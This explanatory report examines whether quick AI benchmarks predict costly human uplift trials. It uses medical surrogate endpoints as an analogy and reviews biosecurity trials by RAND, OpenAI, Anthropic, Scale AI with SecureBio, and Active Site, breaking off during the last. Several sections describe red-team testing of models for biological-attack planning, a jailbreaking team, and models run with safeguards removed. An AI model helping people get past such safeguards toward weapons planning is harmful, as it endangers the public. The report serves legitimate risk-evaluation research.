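# How well cheap AI evaluations predict costly studies of what AI can do

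## What is a proxy evaluation, and what would it mean for it to predict a costlier study?

An AI evaluation is a measurement of what an AI system can do, or of what happens when people use it. Most evaluations of large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) are quick. A developer runs the model through a fixed set of questions or programming tasks, and a script scores the answers the same day. A few evaluations are slow. Researchers recruit people, give the model to some of them and not to others, and observe for weeks what both groups manage to do. Developers and regulators mostly have only quick evaluations, and they treat the results as evidence of what a slow one would find. For example, they reason that a model that answers virology questions better than most virologists will probably help an amateur in a laboratory.

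A proxy evaluation is a fast, cheap measurement that stands in for the outcome researchers care about. A gold-standard study measures that outcome more directly, usually through a randomized trial, but takes longer and costs more. "Gold standard" is a relative term, since these studies have errors too. Biosecurity, software development, medicine and persuasion now have both, so researchers can check the proxies' predictive validity, which is how well their results predict those of gold-standard studies.

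Benchmarks have always depended on this kind of prediction. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of ImageNet, an influential image-classification benchmark whose value lay in what a good score implied about other tasks, because real applications reach far beyond its particular categories. Yet *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) argues that researchers rarely validate current benchmarks against the outcomes they assume the benchmarks represent.

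### The basic terms

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a marking scheme. The theory paper in a driving test is an everyday example. Every candidate gets comparable questions, and the paper is quick to mark and involves no driving.

A satnav illustrates the other terms (all the numbers are invented). Suppose engineers check the device's routes at a desk and find 95% of them correct. That is a standalone score, what the system achieves without a human user. Suppose also that 70% of drivers with the device reach an unfamiliar address within the hour, and 60% of comparable drivers with a paper map do. The assisted performance is 70%, and the uplift is the difference, 10 percentage points. Some researchers state uplift as a ratio instead, here about 1.17. The choice matters because a rise from 1% to 2% is an uplift of only one percentage point but a ratio of 2.

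Suppose researchers want to test whether a satnav helps drivers arrive within the hour. If drivers choose whether to use one, the nervous drivers may all take it, and the results may then reflect their nervousness as much as the satnav's effect. A randomized trial assigns the device at random, so the groups differ only by chance and by the device itself. An uplift trial does this with an AI model. Before the trial starts, the researchers name one outcome as the main test, called the primary endpoint. In the satnav example, this is arrival within the hour. They may also record other outcomes, such as fuel use and wrong turns, but if they measure twenty, at least one will probably look impressive by luck.

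Suppose the trial had 100 drivers in each group. Another 200 drivers would have given somewhat different counts, and a confidence interval shows the size of this uncertainty. A 95% interval comes from a method that captures the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions. For 70 arrivals against 60, it runs from roughly −3 to +23 points. This is a null result because the interval includes zero, but it doesn't show that the satnav does nothing, since the same data fit a gain of 20 points. Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. With only 100 drivers per group, the power to detect a true 10-point gain is about one in three. To reach the usual 80%, the researchers would need about 350 drivers per group.

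### Size, direction and ranking

When people say that a benchmark "predicts" real use, they may mean that it predicts the size of a model's effect, in points, hours or dollars. They may mean that it predicts only the direction, whether people do better or worse with the model than without it. Or they may mean that it predicts how models rank, such as which of several models helps most, or whether each generation helps more than the last.

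A proxy can predict the ranking of models and the direction of an effect without predicting its size. Suppose three models score 50%, 70% and 90% on a benchmark, while people who use them succeed at some task 31%, 33% and 35% of the time, against 30% for people with no model. The benchmark ranks the models perfectly and gets the direction right, but it is nearly useless for estimating the size of the effect. The ranking may be enough for a company choosing which model to sell, but an official deciding whether a model calls for new safeguards needs to know the size. A proxy can also get the direction wrong. In one 2025 trial, experienced developers worked more slowly with AI tools, even though scores on coding benchmarks were rising.

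It is harder to say when a proxy has "overstated" something, because a benchmark score is a percentage of questions and a trial result may be a difference in percentage points or hours, so one can't be subtracted from the other. But the trial result can be compared with a forecast that someone based on the score and expressed in the trial's units. If an expert looked at the satnav's 95% and predicted an uplift of 30 points, that forecast lies above the trial's interval of −3 to +23, so the score, as that expert read it, overstated the benefit. If the expert predicted 15 points, the trial shows no overstatement, even though its result was null. The score understated the benefit if the trial's whole interval lies above the forecast. Without a written forecast, one can usually judge only direction and ranking.

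The comparison is easier when researchers give the same cases to the model alone and to people using the model, and mark both the same way. The gap between them is then the difference in scores. The standalone score is still correct for a model with no user, and any error comes from reading it as a score for people using the model.

### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers faced this problem decades earlier. A trial that waits for patients to die or lose their sight is long and expensive, so they look for a surrogate endpoint, a laboratory measurement or physical sign that changes sooner and takes the place of an outcome the patient would notice. Blood pressure is the standard example of a successful one. Ellenberg (1993), in *Surrogate endpoints*, observed that lowering blood pressure brings no immediate benefit, but that trials had amply shown it was followed by fewer heart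 attacks and strokes, so makers of new blood-pressure drugs had only to show that their drugs lowered it. Three years later, Fleming and DeMets, in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials*, were more cautious. They accepted blood pressure as a guide for low-dose diuretics, which trials had tested for their effect on deaths and strokes, but warned that a newer class of drug might lower blood pressure and do harm in some other way.

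Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, had proposed a strict rule for using the word at all. A measurement is a surrogate only if a test for "no treatment effect" on the measurement is also a valid test for "no treatment effect" on the true outcome. To make this workable he set two main criteria. The surrogate has to carry information about the outcome, so that knowing it changes one's estimate of a patient's risk. And once one knows the surrogate, knowing the treatment must add nothing. With S for the patient's surrogate measurements so far, x for the treatment, and λ for the rate at which the true outcome (death, say) occurs at time t:

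λ(t | S, x) = λ(t | S)

This means that two patients with the same surrogate history face the same risk whichever drug they take, so the drug's whole effect on the outcome has to show up in the surrogate. Prentice also had to rule out treatments whose effects on the surrogate happen to cancel out exactly in average risk.

A measurement is therefore a surrogate only for particular treatments, and readers of AI benchmarks could apply the same principle directly. In Prentice's example, blood pressure may be a surrogate for comparing blood-pressure drugs but is unlikely to be one for comparing drugs that lower cholesterol.

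Prentice's criteria are hard to verify. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression* applied a common version of them to multiple sclerosis. In this version, the treatment must improve both the outcome and the surrogate, the two must correlate, and the effect on the outcome must lose statistical significance after adjustment for the surrogate. The last condition is weak, since an effect can lose significance merely because the trial is small. The reporting guideline *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* calls the criteria conceptually important but of limited use in practice.

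The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) revealed the classic failure of a proxy. Irregular beats from the heart's lower chambers are associated with almost four times the risk of death from cardiac complications. Three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, suppressed these beats, and the US Food and Drug Administration approved them for patients with life-threatening or severely symptomatic arrhythmias. According to Fleming and DeMets, more than 200,000 people a year in the United States eventually took them, although no trial had tested whether suppressing the beats reduced deaths. CAST's investigators selected heart-attack survivors whose irregular beats the drugs suppressed and randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo. After an average of ten months, NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reported, 63 of 755 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of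 743 on placebo (3.5%). The investigators stopped the encainide and flecainide arms early, and later results showed a higher risk of death with moricizine as well.

Every patient the investigators randomized had already shown a response in the surrogate, but the death rate more than doubled. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* uses these drugs to illustrate the "surrogate paradox", in which a treatment improves the surrogate and a better surrogate is associated with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse.

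### Why correlation is not enough

Fleming and DeMets argued that correlating with an outcome does not make a measure a valid surrogate for it, and they described four ways such a measure can fail. The surrogate may be a by-product of the disease rather than a step in how the disease causes the outcome. The disease may cause the outcome through several pathways, while the drug blocks only the one that involves the surrogate. The drug may also work through a pathway that doesn't affect the surrogate, so the surrogate understates the benefit. Finally, the drug may have unintended effects, the possibility to which they gave the most weight.

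A stronger correlation does not solve this problem, and *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (2003) shows why with two straight lines. If we invent numbers for these lines, harm might always equal the surrogate among untreated patients and always be twice the surrogate among treated patients. The correlation is perfect within each group, yet when the drug lowers the average surrogate from 10 to 7, average harm rises from 10 to 14. The paper's real-life parallel is finasteride. Fewer men on the drug than on placebo had prostate cancer, but a larger fraction had high-grade cancer, which a count of cancers alone would not show.

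*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) separates two correlations that people often confuse. Among patients, a good surrogate result may go with longer survival. Among trials, a larger treatment effect on the surrogate may go with a larger effect on survival. Only the correlation among trials lets researchers predict the result of the next trial. In operable breast cancer, patients whose tumour had vanished by the time of surgery had less than half the rate of later relapse, progression or death (a hazard ratio of 0.44). But across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, a treatment's effect on how often tumours vanished explained about 3% of the variation in its effect on that later outcome. Patients with milder disease do well on both measures whatever the drug does, which is enough to produce a correlation among patients without one among trials. Some surrogates do predict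 treatment effects well. In one subtype of breast cancer, a treatment's effect on disease-free survival explained 85% of the variation in its effect on overall survival.

A surrogate can also become less predictive over time. Buyse and colleagues report that in advanced colorectal cancer the trial-level figure was 98% when patients had few options after their first treatment failed, and 46% in a later set of trials, when more options were available. Similarly, an AI benchmark could predict well for one generation of models and users but badly for the next.

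When surrogate endpoints are wrong, they tend to overstate a treatment's benefit. *Surrogate endpoints in trials* (Ciani, Manyara and colleagues, 2022) cites an analysis in which trials that used a surrogate as the primary endpoint estimated benefits more than 40% larger than trials that used an outcome patients care about (a ratio of 1.46, with a 95% interval from 1.05 to 2.04). The interval is wide, and its lower end is close to no difference.

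*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) draws on surrogate outcomes to argue that even a well-designed benchmark leaves certain gaps between testing and use. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) applies trial-level surrogacy to the testing of LLM systems. That approach needs many pairs of benchmark results and trial results, and AI research has few of them. The AI case is also harder because a standalone score comes from a model with no person present, whereas cardiologists counted irregular beats in the same patients whose survival they followed. This makes the score more like a test-tube result than a blood-pressure reading.

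### A chain of steps

How much can the missing person matter? Take a model that gives the right answer 90% of the time to a well-put question. Suppose that users ask the right question 60% of the time, recognise a good answer 70% of the time, and carry it out correctly 50% of the time. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the steps are independent:

0.90 × 0.60 × 0.70 × 0.50 = 0.19

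Suppose people succeed at a task 19% of the time with a model that is right 90% of the time, and a new model is right 99% of the time. The new model makes a tenth as many errors, which would be a large improvement on a benchmark, but user success rises only to 21%, which is as high as a perfect model could take it. A trial comparing the two models would need about 7,000 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Uplift is the gain over what people achieve without the model, so if they succeed 15% of the time with a search engine, the first model's uplift is 4 percentage points.

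The 19% estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the steps are independent. If the users who ask well are also the ones who recognise and carry out good advice, success could be as high as 50%, the rate of the weakest step. Three independent attempts would raise success from 19% to 47%, if there is some way to tell when an attempt has failed. A model might also improve the other steps, for example by asking the user for missing details. If that raised the 60% to 80%, overall success would rise to 25% with no change in the standalone score, so a benchmark would understate the progress.

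The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* describes a trial with nearly 1,300 people in which similar links failed. Users often did not know what information to give the model, slight changes in wording produced very different answers, and replies mixed good and bad advice that users struggled to tell apart.

### What the two kinds of study cost

Benchmarks are cheap to rerun but can be expensive to build. Righetti, in a post for METR, an AI evaluation organisation, puts the cost of the Active Site trial at $1.9 million, or roughly $12,400 per participant. In that trial, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks over eight weeks, and the researchers detected no significant effect of AI on success across the core tasks together. By the same account, the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of expert troubleshooting questions, cost an estimated $0.4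 million, and LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark, cost $2.9 million. Drug trials can cost far more. *Scoping and targeted reviews to support development of SPIRIT and CONSORT extensions* cites median estimates of up to $21.4 million for phase three trials, the large final trials before approval.

Rerunning a benchmark on a new model saves money, but Righetti argues that the saving shrinks if the benchmark was meant to show that models fall short of experts, because models now pass most such benchmarks within months. He adds that a trial's costs are mostly fixed, so including another model costs little once the participants are there. He helped to run the trial and wants more of them, so he may be biased, but this hardly affects the dollar figures.

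Time is the bigger obstacle. The trial took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it ran. Companies usually have only days or a few weeks between the end of training and deployment. Righetti therefore proposes running trials about twice a year to test the predictive validity of the benchmarks that companies would keep using for each release. The proposal assumes that a company can still tighten a model's safeguards after release.

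Trials have flaws of their own. They may have too few participants, or participants unlike the people of concern. People in the control group may use a model anyway. Participants may have had too little practice (in the Active Site trial, 40% never uploaded an image to the model), and outsiders may need months to build the tools that make a model more useful. The outcome measured may also be poorly chosen. *Why clinical trial outcomes fail to translate into benefits for patients* lists surrogates among badly chosen outcomes, so even a "gold-standard" study can rest on a proxy. Some researchers doubt that uplift studies should use significance tests at all. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) tried out its protocol on volunteers and concluded that such studies should describe how AI changes people's behaviour rather than pursue statistical power. These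 descriptions can explain why AI did or did not help, but they don't provide an estimate precise enough to test a benchmark's prediction.

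## What did trials of AI help with biological planning and knowledge questions find?

Researchers can run an uplift trial in biology without a laboratory. They ask people with a model and people with only the internet to plan a biological attack or answer hard biology questions, then grade the written responses. Such a trial is more realistic than a benchmark because it shows how much of a model's knowledge people manage to use, but less realistic than a laboratory trial because it can't show whether anyone could carry out the plan.

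### Two null results in 2024

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports an early trial of this kind, which RAND, a US policy research institute, ran with two models from the summer of 2023. RAND formed 12 "red cells", teams of three researchers who played attackers, and aimed to give each cell a strategist, someone with biology experience and someone with LLM experience. It also wrote four scenarios. For each scenario, one cell had only the internet, a second also had a model called LLM A, and a third had the internet and LLM B. The cells had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per member, to write an attack plan.

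Four experts in biology and four in security scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless), discussed them over two days and scored them again. The main measure, viability, was the geometric mean of a plan's biological score B and its operational score O:

viability = √(B × O)

A plan that scores 9 for operations and 1 for biology gets 3 overall, where an ordinary average would give 5. The lower score makes sense because an attack needs both parts to work.

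The internet-only plans averaged 3.52, and the plans from cells with a model averaged 0.22 points lower, at 3.30. If the models made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time (p = 0.64). Cells with LLM A scored 0.12 points higher than the internet-only cells and cells with LLM B scored 0.56 points lower, but neither difference was statistically significant. No cell wrote a plan that the experts considered good enough for a real attack.

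Twelve plans are too few to draw strong conclusions from. The published scores imply a 95% interval for the change in score of about −1.2 to +0.8 points. Mouton and colleagues estimated that they could have detected a change of about one point, and that they would have needed ten times as many cells to detect a change of 0.22. Even the one-point estimate is optimistic, because with this much variation between cells, a true one-point gain would have reached significance only about half the time. One point is also a large change, given that the internet-only plans ranged from 2.99 to 4.32.

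Much of the variation in scores came from who was in each cell. RAND added two cells whose members had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or LLMs, and these scored lowest and third-lowest of the 15 cells, even though they had a model. It also added a cell of people skilled at jailbreaking, or getting round a model's safeguards. That cell scored highest, at 5.24, but its plan was marked by fewer experts and did not go through the discussion stage, which lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Its members seem to have succeeded mainly by reading published papers closely, and there was no sign in the chat logs that jailbreaking had helped them.

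Refusals make the result harder to interpret. LLM A refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to Google. LLM B answered more readily, but its users spent time checking its answers. The trial therefore measured what people could get from two public models with their safeguards on, rather than the models' knowledge.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger study, published the same month. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. A randomly chosen half of each group could use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half could use only the internet. Everyone worked alone on five research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, and usually spent 20 to 30 minutes on each. The graders did not know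 who had used GPT-4.

GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy score by 0.88 points on a 10-point scale and the students' by 0.25. It raised completeness scores by 0.82 and 0.41 points, though OpenAI cautioned that people with a model may simply write down more of what they find. GPT-4 didn't save time. None of the differences was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests, but the study could detect only very large effects. With 25 people per group, an ordinary two-sided test has 80% power only if the true difference is about 0.8 standard deviations, and the correction raises that figure.

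The study can't establish that experts benefit more from GPT-4 than students do, because the two groups used different versions of the model. The experts used a research version that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students used the ordinary version. About 10% of the students' conversations contained a refusal, compared with 1% of the experts'. Some participants in both GPT-4 groups never opened a conversation with the model, and nobody had a version that could browse the web. Both facts would tend to make the measured gains smaller than what GPT-4 could have provided.

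### How "not significant" became "no effect"

Critics of OpenAI's study objected mainly to its use of the Bonferroni correction, which guards against chance results by dividing the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. With 20 tests, for example, the threshold falls to 0.0025. OpenAI tested every outcome separately for each task and each group, so its threshold was strict. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the accuracy difference would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy.

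Marcus, in *When looked at carefully*, called the footnote "extremely dubious". He considered 0.88 points a large gain and noted that people with GPT-4 were more accurate in virtually every condition. He has a good case that the correction was a poor fit for the question. A test of whether GPT-4 helped at all doesn't require a significant result on each task, and OpenAI wrote that missing a real danger could do much more harm than a false alarm. But choosing total accuracy after seeing the data would also have been a poor test. A primary endpoint would have settled which outcome to test, but OpenAI reported five outcomes without singling one out.

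Many readers, and sometimes the researchers, treated the two null results as evidence of no uplift. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, quoted RAND's conclusion that large language models "do not increase the risk" of a biological attack by a non-state actor. He said this might be an overstatement because the trial had measured only planning. RAND's abstract has a more careful version, that the models "did not measurably change the risk", and Mouton and colleagues wrote that their results could not rule out a risk. But they also concluded that attack planning was beyond the capability of 2023's models, and a trial with an interval from −1.2 to +0.8 can't establish that.

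Summaries of these studies mostly left out the nuance. Two forum posts were titled *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs* and *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs*, and *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low* called the additional risk "negligible". OpenAI summarised RAND's study as concluding that LLMs did not increase access to information. OpenAI's own headline finding, that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift", was also too strong. The average gain was mild, but the study could detect only very large effects, so it couldn't rule out a gain that was more than mild.

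### Planning trials with Claude

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran trials that used smaller groups and looked for larger differences. It argued that a quiz score was not enough to judge how much AI contributes to biological risk, and that tests should involve real people and compare the model with the internet. For Claude Opus 4, released in 2025, it gave participants up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes groups of 8 to 10 contractors. The control group had basic internet resources, while the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed rubric. The Institute compared seven AI companies and listed a trial of this kind only for Anthropic.

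Removing the safeguards avoided the refusals that had been a problem for RAND's cells. The website AI for Less Suffering quotes Anthropic's finding that people with Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, scored much higher than the control group and made substantially fewer critical mistakes. Given these results, Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached the level of danger called ASL-3, according to the model's safety test report, *System card* (2025). Anthropic released Opus 4 with the stricter safeguards for that level.

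A trial with about nine people per group has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is at least about 1.4 standard deviations, which means the typical person with the model would outscore about 92% of the control group. When such a small trial finds a significant effect, its estimate tends to be too high, because smaller estimates would not have reached significance. Anthropic's result is good evidence that Opus 4 helped people write better plans, but weak evidence about how much it helped.

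Anthropic also asked specialists to probe Opus 4, and they noted more risk in parts of the acquisition process. The Stack's *Claude 4 of blackmail, bioweapons and bad code* quotes the card's judgement that the models still made "critical errors" that would have stopped many actors from succeeding.

Later trials used people with more training. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic reported that PhD-level biologists scored 1.97 times as high on a virology planning task with the model as with the internet alone. For the 2026 Claude Mythos Preview card, Anthropic drew on 33 PhD-level biologists for two trials, one on virology protocols and one on catastrophic scenarios. On the virology task, they averaged 0.64 out of 1 with the model and 0.37 without it, a ratio of about 1.7. This ratio is lower even though Mythos Preview is the stronger model, but ratios are hard to compare between trials because they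 depend as much on the control group as on the model.

*Section 2*, hugobowne's online summary of the card, reports that biologists with Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical failures in their virology protocols, compared with 6.6 for Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for Opus 4.5. Nobody produced a complete protocol. People did worse with Opus 4.6 than with the older Opus 4.5, though that may be chance in such small groups. Mythos Preview also beat Opus 4.6 on the Virology Capabilities Test, by 0.574 to 0.483, so the benchmark and the trial rank these two models in the same order. In the catastrophic scenario trial, graders found no plan that was both greatly improved by the model's help and credible to carry out, according to hugobowne's *CB Threat Models*.

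Anthropic's more recent judgements are less reassuring. It judged that Mythos 5, released in June 2026, could help with known weapons (CB-1) but had not reached the level for novel ones (CB-2). It described this as "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the model's successor, objected that Anthropic had developed no new automated tests for CB-2 since at least late May 2026. It also estimated that people in one comparison had 2 to 10 times the model's resources. If that estimate is right, the cheap test may have understated what the model can do.

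### Novices on eight sets of biology questions

Scale AI, an AI data and evaluation company, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, ran the largest test of benchmark questions with human users. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of tasks, ranging from multiple-choice questions to programming and a long virology exercise. Participants had 90 minutes for most of the multiple-choice questions and up to 13 hours for the longest exercise. The treatment group could consult several leading 2025 models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and compare their answers. The control group could use the internet but no LLMs.

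Ten people, most with degrees in subjects such as English, psychology or film, answered the written and multiple-choice questions over two months. They alternated between working with and without the models, so each person served as their own comparison. Another 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds and some programming experience did the longer tasks. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to one condition, and each typically did one task.

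The headline result is that novices with models were "4.16 times more accurate", with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The interval is for an odds ratio, which is easy to misread as a ratio of accuracies. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so 5% accuracy means odds of 1 to 19. After adjustment, accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points, from about 5% to over 17%, which is roughly 3.5 times as high. This is a large effect, though five in six answers were still wrong.

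The average scores varied a lot between task sets:

| Task set | Novices with models | Comparison scores |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 27.7% | Novices without models 5.1%; experts 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | Novices without models 10.4%; experts 31.0%; average standalone model 41.1% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | Experts 32.5%; best standalone model 49.2% |
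| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | Best standalone model 60.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | Average standalone model 10.7%; best standalone model 21.1% |
| One coding task from the Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark | 77.8% | Novices without models 16.7% |
| Long-Form Virology | 53.4% | Novices without models 58.2% |

Novices with models beat experts on three of the four sets that had an expert baseline. The comparison favors the novices, because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no LLMs, while novices could spend 90 minutes on the same kind of question. The result is still relevant to misuse, since an attacker has time, but it doesn't mean that a novice with a model is as capable as an expert.

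Models working alone often did better than novices using them. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, a novice who had copied the best model's answers would have scored about 24 points more than the average novice with models. Part of this gap arises because the researchers picked the best model after marking the answers, which participants couldn't do. Participants also struggled to recognise good answers. About 83% tried to verify the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing models. When they reported being 100% confident, they were right only about 45% of the time. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

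The opposite seems true on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, where novices working with models beat every model alone. Zhang and colleagues suggest that repeated interaction helps on open-ended questions. Another possible explanation is that a few participants found questions from this set posted in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on it early. The set also had only 18 questions, with one participant on each, so it is weak evidence that people improve on the models' answers.

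In Long-Form Virology, the control group scored slightly higher than the treatment group, though the difference was not significant. The researchers had given everyone the key published paper, and they suggest this removed most of the advantage of using a model. If so, part of the gain on the other sets may come from finding the right information quickly, and people who already had that information would gain less. Other possible reasons are that the researchers accidentally left out a required part of the participants' instructions and that some models refused to answer.

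Refusals were otherwise a much smaller obstacle than in RAND's trial. Of the participants with models, 89.6% gave no indication of difficulty getting past safeguards. That figure may include people whose questions never triggered a refusal, so it isn't an exact measure of how often the safeguards worked.

The study has serious limitations. The design called for nearly 400 written and multiple-choice answers, but they came from only ten people, so the study is better at showing how the effect varies between questions than between people. Participants chose their tasks from a shared list that put the least-completed sets first, and they alternated between conditions in a fixed order rather than at random. Everyone knew whether they had a model. Participants were mostly paid by the hour with no bonus for correct answers, which gave them little reason to cheat and perhaps little reason to persist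 without a model. On questions that require identifying every correct statement among 4 to 10, blind guessing succeeds between 6% and 0.1% of the time. The control group's 5.1% on the Virology Capabilities Test is close to chance, and any ratio to such a small number will look dramatic.

The outcome in this study is itself a benchmark score, because participants succeeded by giving the answers that the test's makers had written down. The study is therefore a good check on whether people can extract a model's knowledge. Participants extracted a good deal of it, but less than the best standalone scores implied. The study does not independently check whether the questions matter for laboratory work.

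### Newer models or easier outcomes?

Test scores rose quickly over the same period. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reports that models were mostly below expert baselines on public biology benchmarks in early 2023, and later passed them so clearly that most of these benchmarks stopped being informative. Uplift in the trials also rose, from no significant effect in early 2024 to large gains in 2025 and 2026. The early null results fit the early scores reasonably well, since a model that scores below experts and refuses many detailed questions probably wouldn't help much.

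But the trials changed along with the models. RAND asked teams for a whole plan and used public models with safeguards, while Zhang and colleagues asked individuals separate questions with known answers. None of these trials gave comparable people a 2023 model and a 2025 model for the same task, so nobody can say how much of the increase came from better models. OpenAI's study suggests that the choice of outcome matters. Experts gained 0.88 points on narrow questions using a 2023 model that did not refuse. RAND's teams used models from the same year and had no measurable gain on whole plans. OpenAI listed the lack of refusals, its larger sample, and the different tasks and scoring as possible reasons for the difference.

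The best evidence that newer models help more comes from Anthropic's trials, where the task changed less. People did especially well with Opus 4, and biologists made fewer critical failures with Mythos Preview than with its predecessors. This evidence is noisy, as the poor result for Opus 4.6 shows, but easier tests don't explain the whole increase.

As models improve, scores on whole plans also rise differently from scores on separate questions. Suppose a plan has ten necessary steps, and a person has the same independent chance of getting each one right (the numbers are invented). At 60% per step, 0.6% of plans are complete. At 80% it is 11%, and at 95% it is 60%. The rise from 60% to 80% would look impressive on a benchmark, but a group of ten people in a trial would probably still produce at most one complete plan. At 95%, they would produce about six. So the finding that even the best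 plans had critical flaws, which held from RAND's trial to Mythos Preview's, is little help in predicting when it will stop being true. Partial scores are more informative, if the marking allows them. Walsh noted that OpenAI's participants lost credit for later steps once they missed an early one, so someone with a single early mistake could score about the same as someone who knew nothing.

Experts who have seen this evidence disagree about what it means for amateurs. Brent and McKelvey (2025) concluded that models could already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. Their RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argues from examples and reports no trial. Epoch AI considered the existing evaluations only weak evidence for that conclusion because they leave out the physical work, and thought that answering the sceptics would probably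 take trials in which people do that work.

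## Did high virology scores carry over to novices in a real laboratory?

One trial has since had people do the laboratory work themselves. Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran it in the summer of 2025, partly because of a benchmark result. Righetti, who helped run the trial, recalls in METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026) that OpenAI's o3 had just outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Nobody knew whether novices could use such a model to do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do.

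### What the Virology Capabilities Test measures

Those questions came from the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which SecureBio built with the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Many biology benchmarks test knowledge of facts, but the VCT was meant to test whether someone whose experiment has gone wrong can interpret an ambiguous result, often a picture, and decide what to do next. Much of this skill is tacit knowledge, which people pick up at the bench or from colleagues and rarely write down.

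SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes how the makers built the test. They recruited virologists with at least a year of graduate-level research (the average was nearly six), and 68 of them submitted more than 500 questions from their own laboratory experience. Other experts reviewed and edited the questions without knowing who had written them. The makers then removed any question that non-experts could answer by searching the web, which left 322 questions, 221 with an image and 101 with text only. A candidate can answer in free text or choose from a list.

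SecureBio set a human baseline by giving each expert questions from the areas that the expert claimed to know best. About three dozen experts took part, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, and *AIs are expert-level at many virology skills*, a forum post about the test, reports that they had internet access. The experts averaged 22.1% on their questions, while o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test.

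The 94% figure comes from comparing o3 with each expert on only the questions that expert had answered. SecureBio found that o3 scored higher than 94% of the experts, or all but about two of the three dozen. That is impressive, but o3 still got more than half of the whole test wrong. Percentiles can also make models look further apart than they are. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, scored 33.6% and was already at the 75th percentile.

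SecureBio explains that experts did badly on questions written by other experts because each answer is the consensus of a few virologists. Individual experts were worse than expected at identifying this consensus, while the leading models were surprisingly good at it. Models also consistently disagreed with the answer key on a few questions, and SecureBio has begun to ask how to measure progress once experts are no longer a reliable standard. A high score therefore shows that a model gives the advice a small panel of virologists would agree on, but not whether that advice would make the experiment work. The test also leaves out general methods of molecular and cellular biology, on which Active Site's novices spent much of their time.

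*LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025, and found that the top score on the VCT's text-only questions more than quadrupled. By May 2026, the latest models scored 55% to 61%, about level with teams of top virologists, according to the Hindustan Times article. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) places its developer's own model among the highest scorers. It used only the text questions from a 279-question version of the test, on which experts scored 21.1%. Scores from different versions aren't strictly comparable, but this can hardly explain a gap as wide as that between 22% and 60%.

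SecureBio concluded from the 2025 scores that a first-year graduate student or an undergraduate could now describe a failed experiment to a model, show it an image and get guidance comparable to a senior colleague's. This is close to a prediction about the people Active Site recruited.

### How the Active Site trial worked

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 153 people to two groups. The 76 people in the control group could use the internet, and the other 77 could also use LLMs. Both groups had 39 four-hour laboratory sessions over eight weeks.

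None of the novices had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most (81%) were undergraduates, and half were from the biological sciences. Those who took a test of nonverbal reasoning averaged about 115, compared with a population average of 100.

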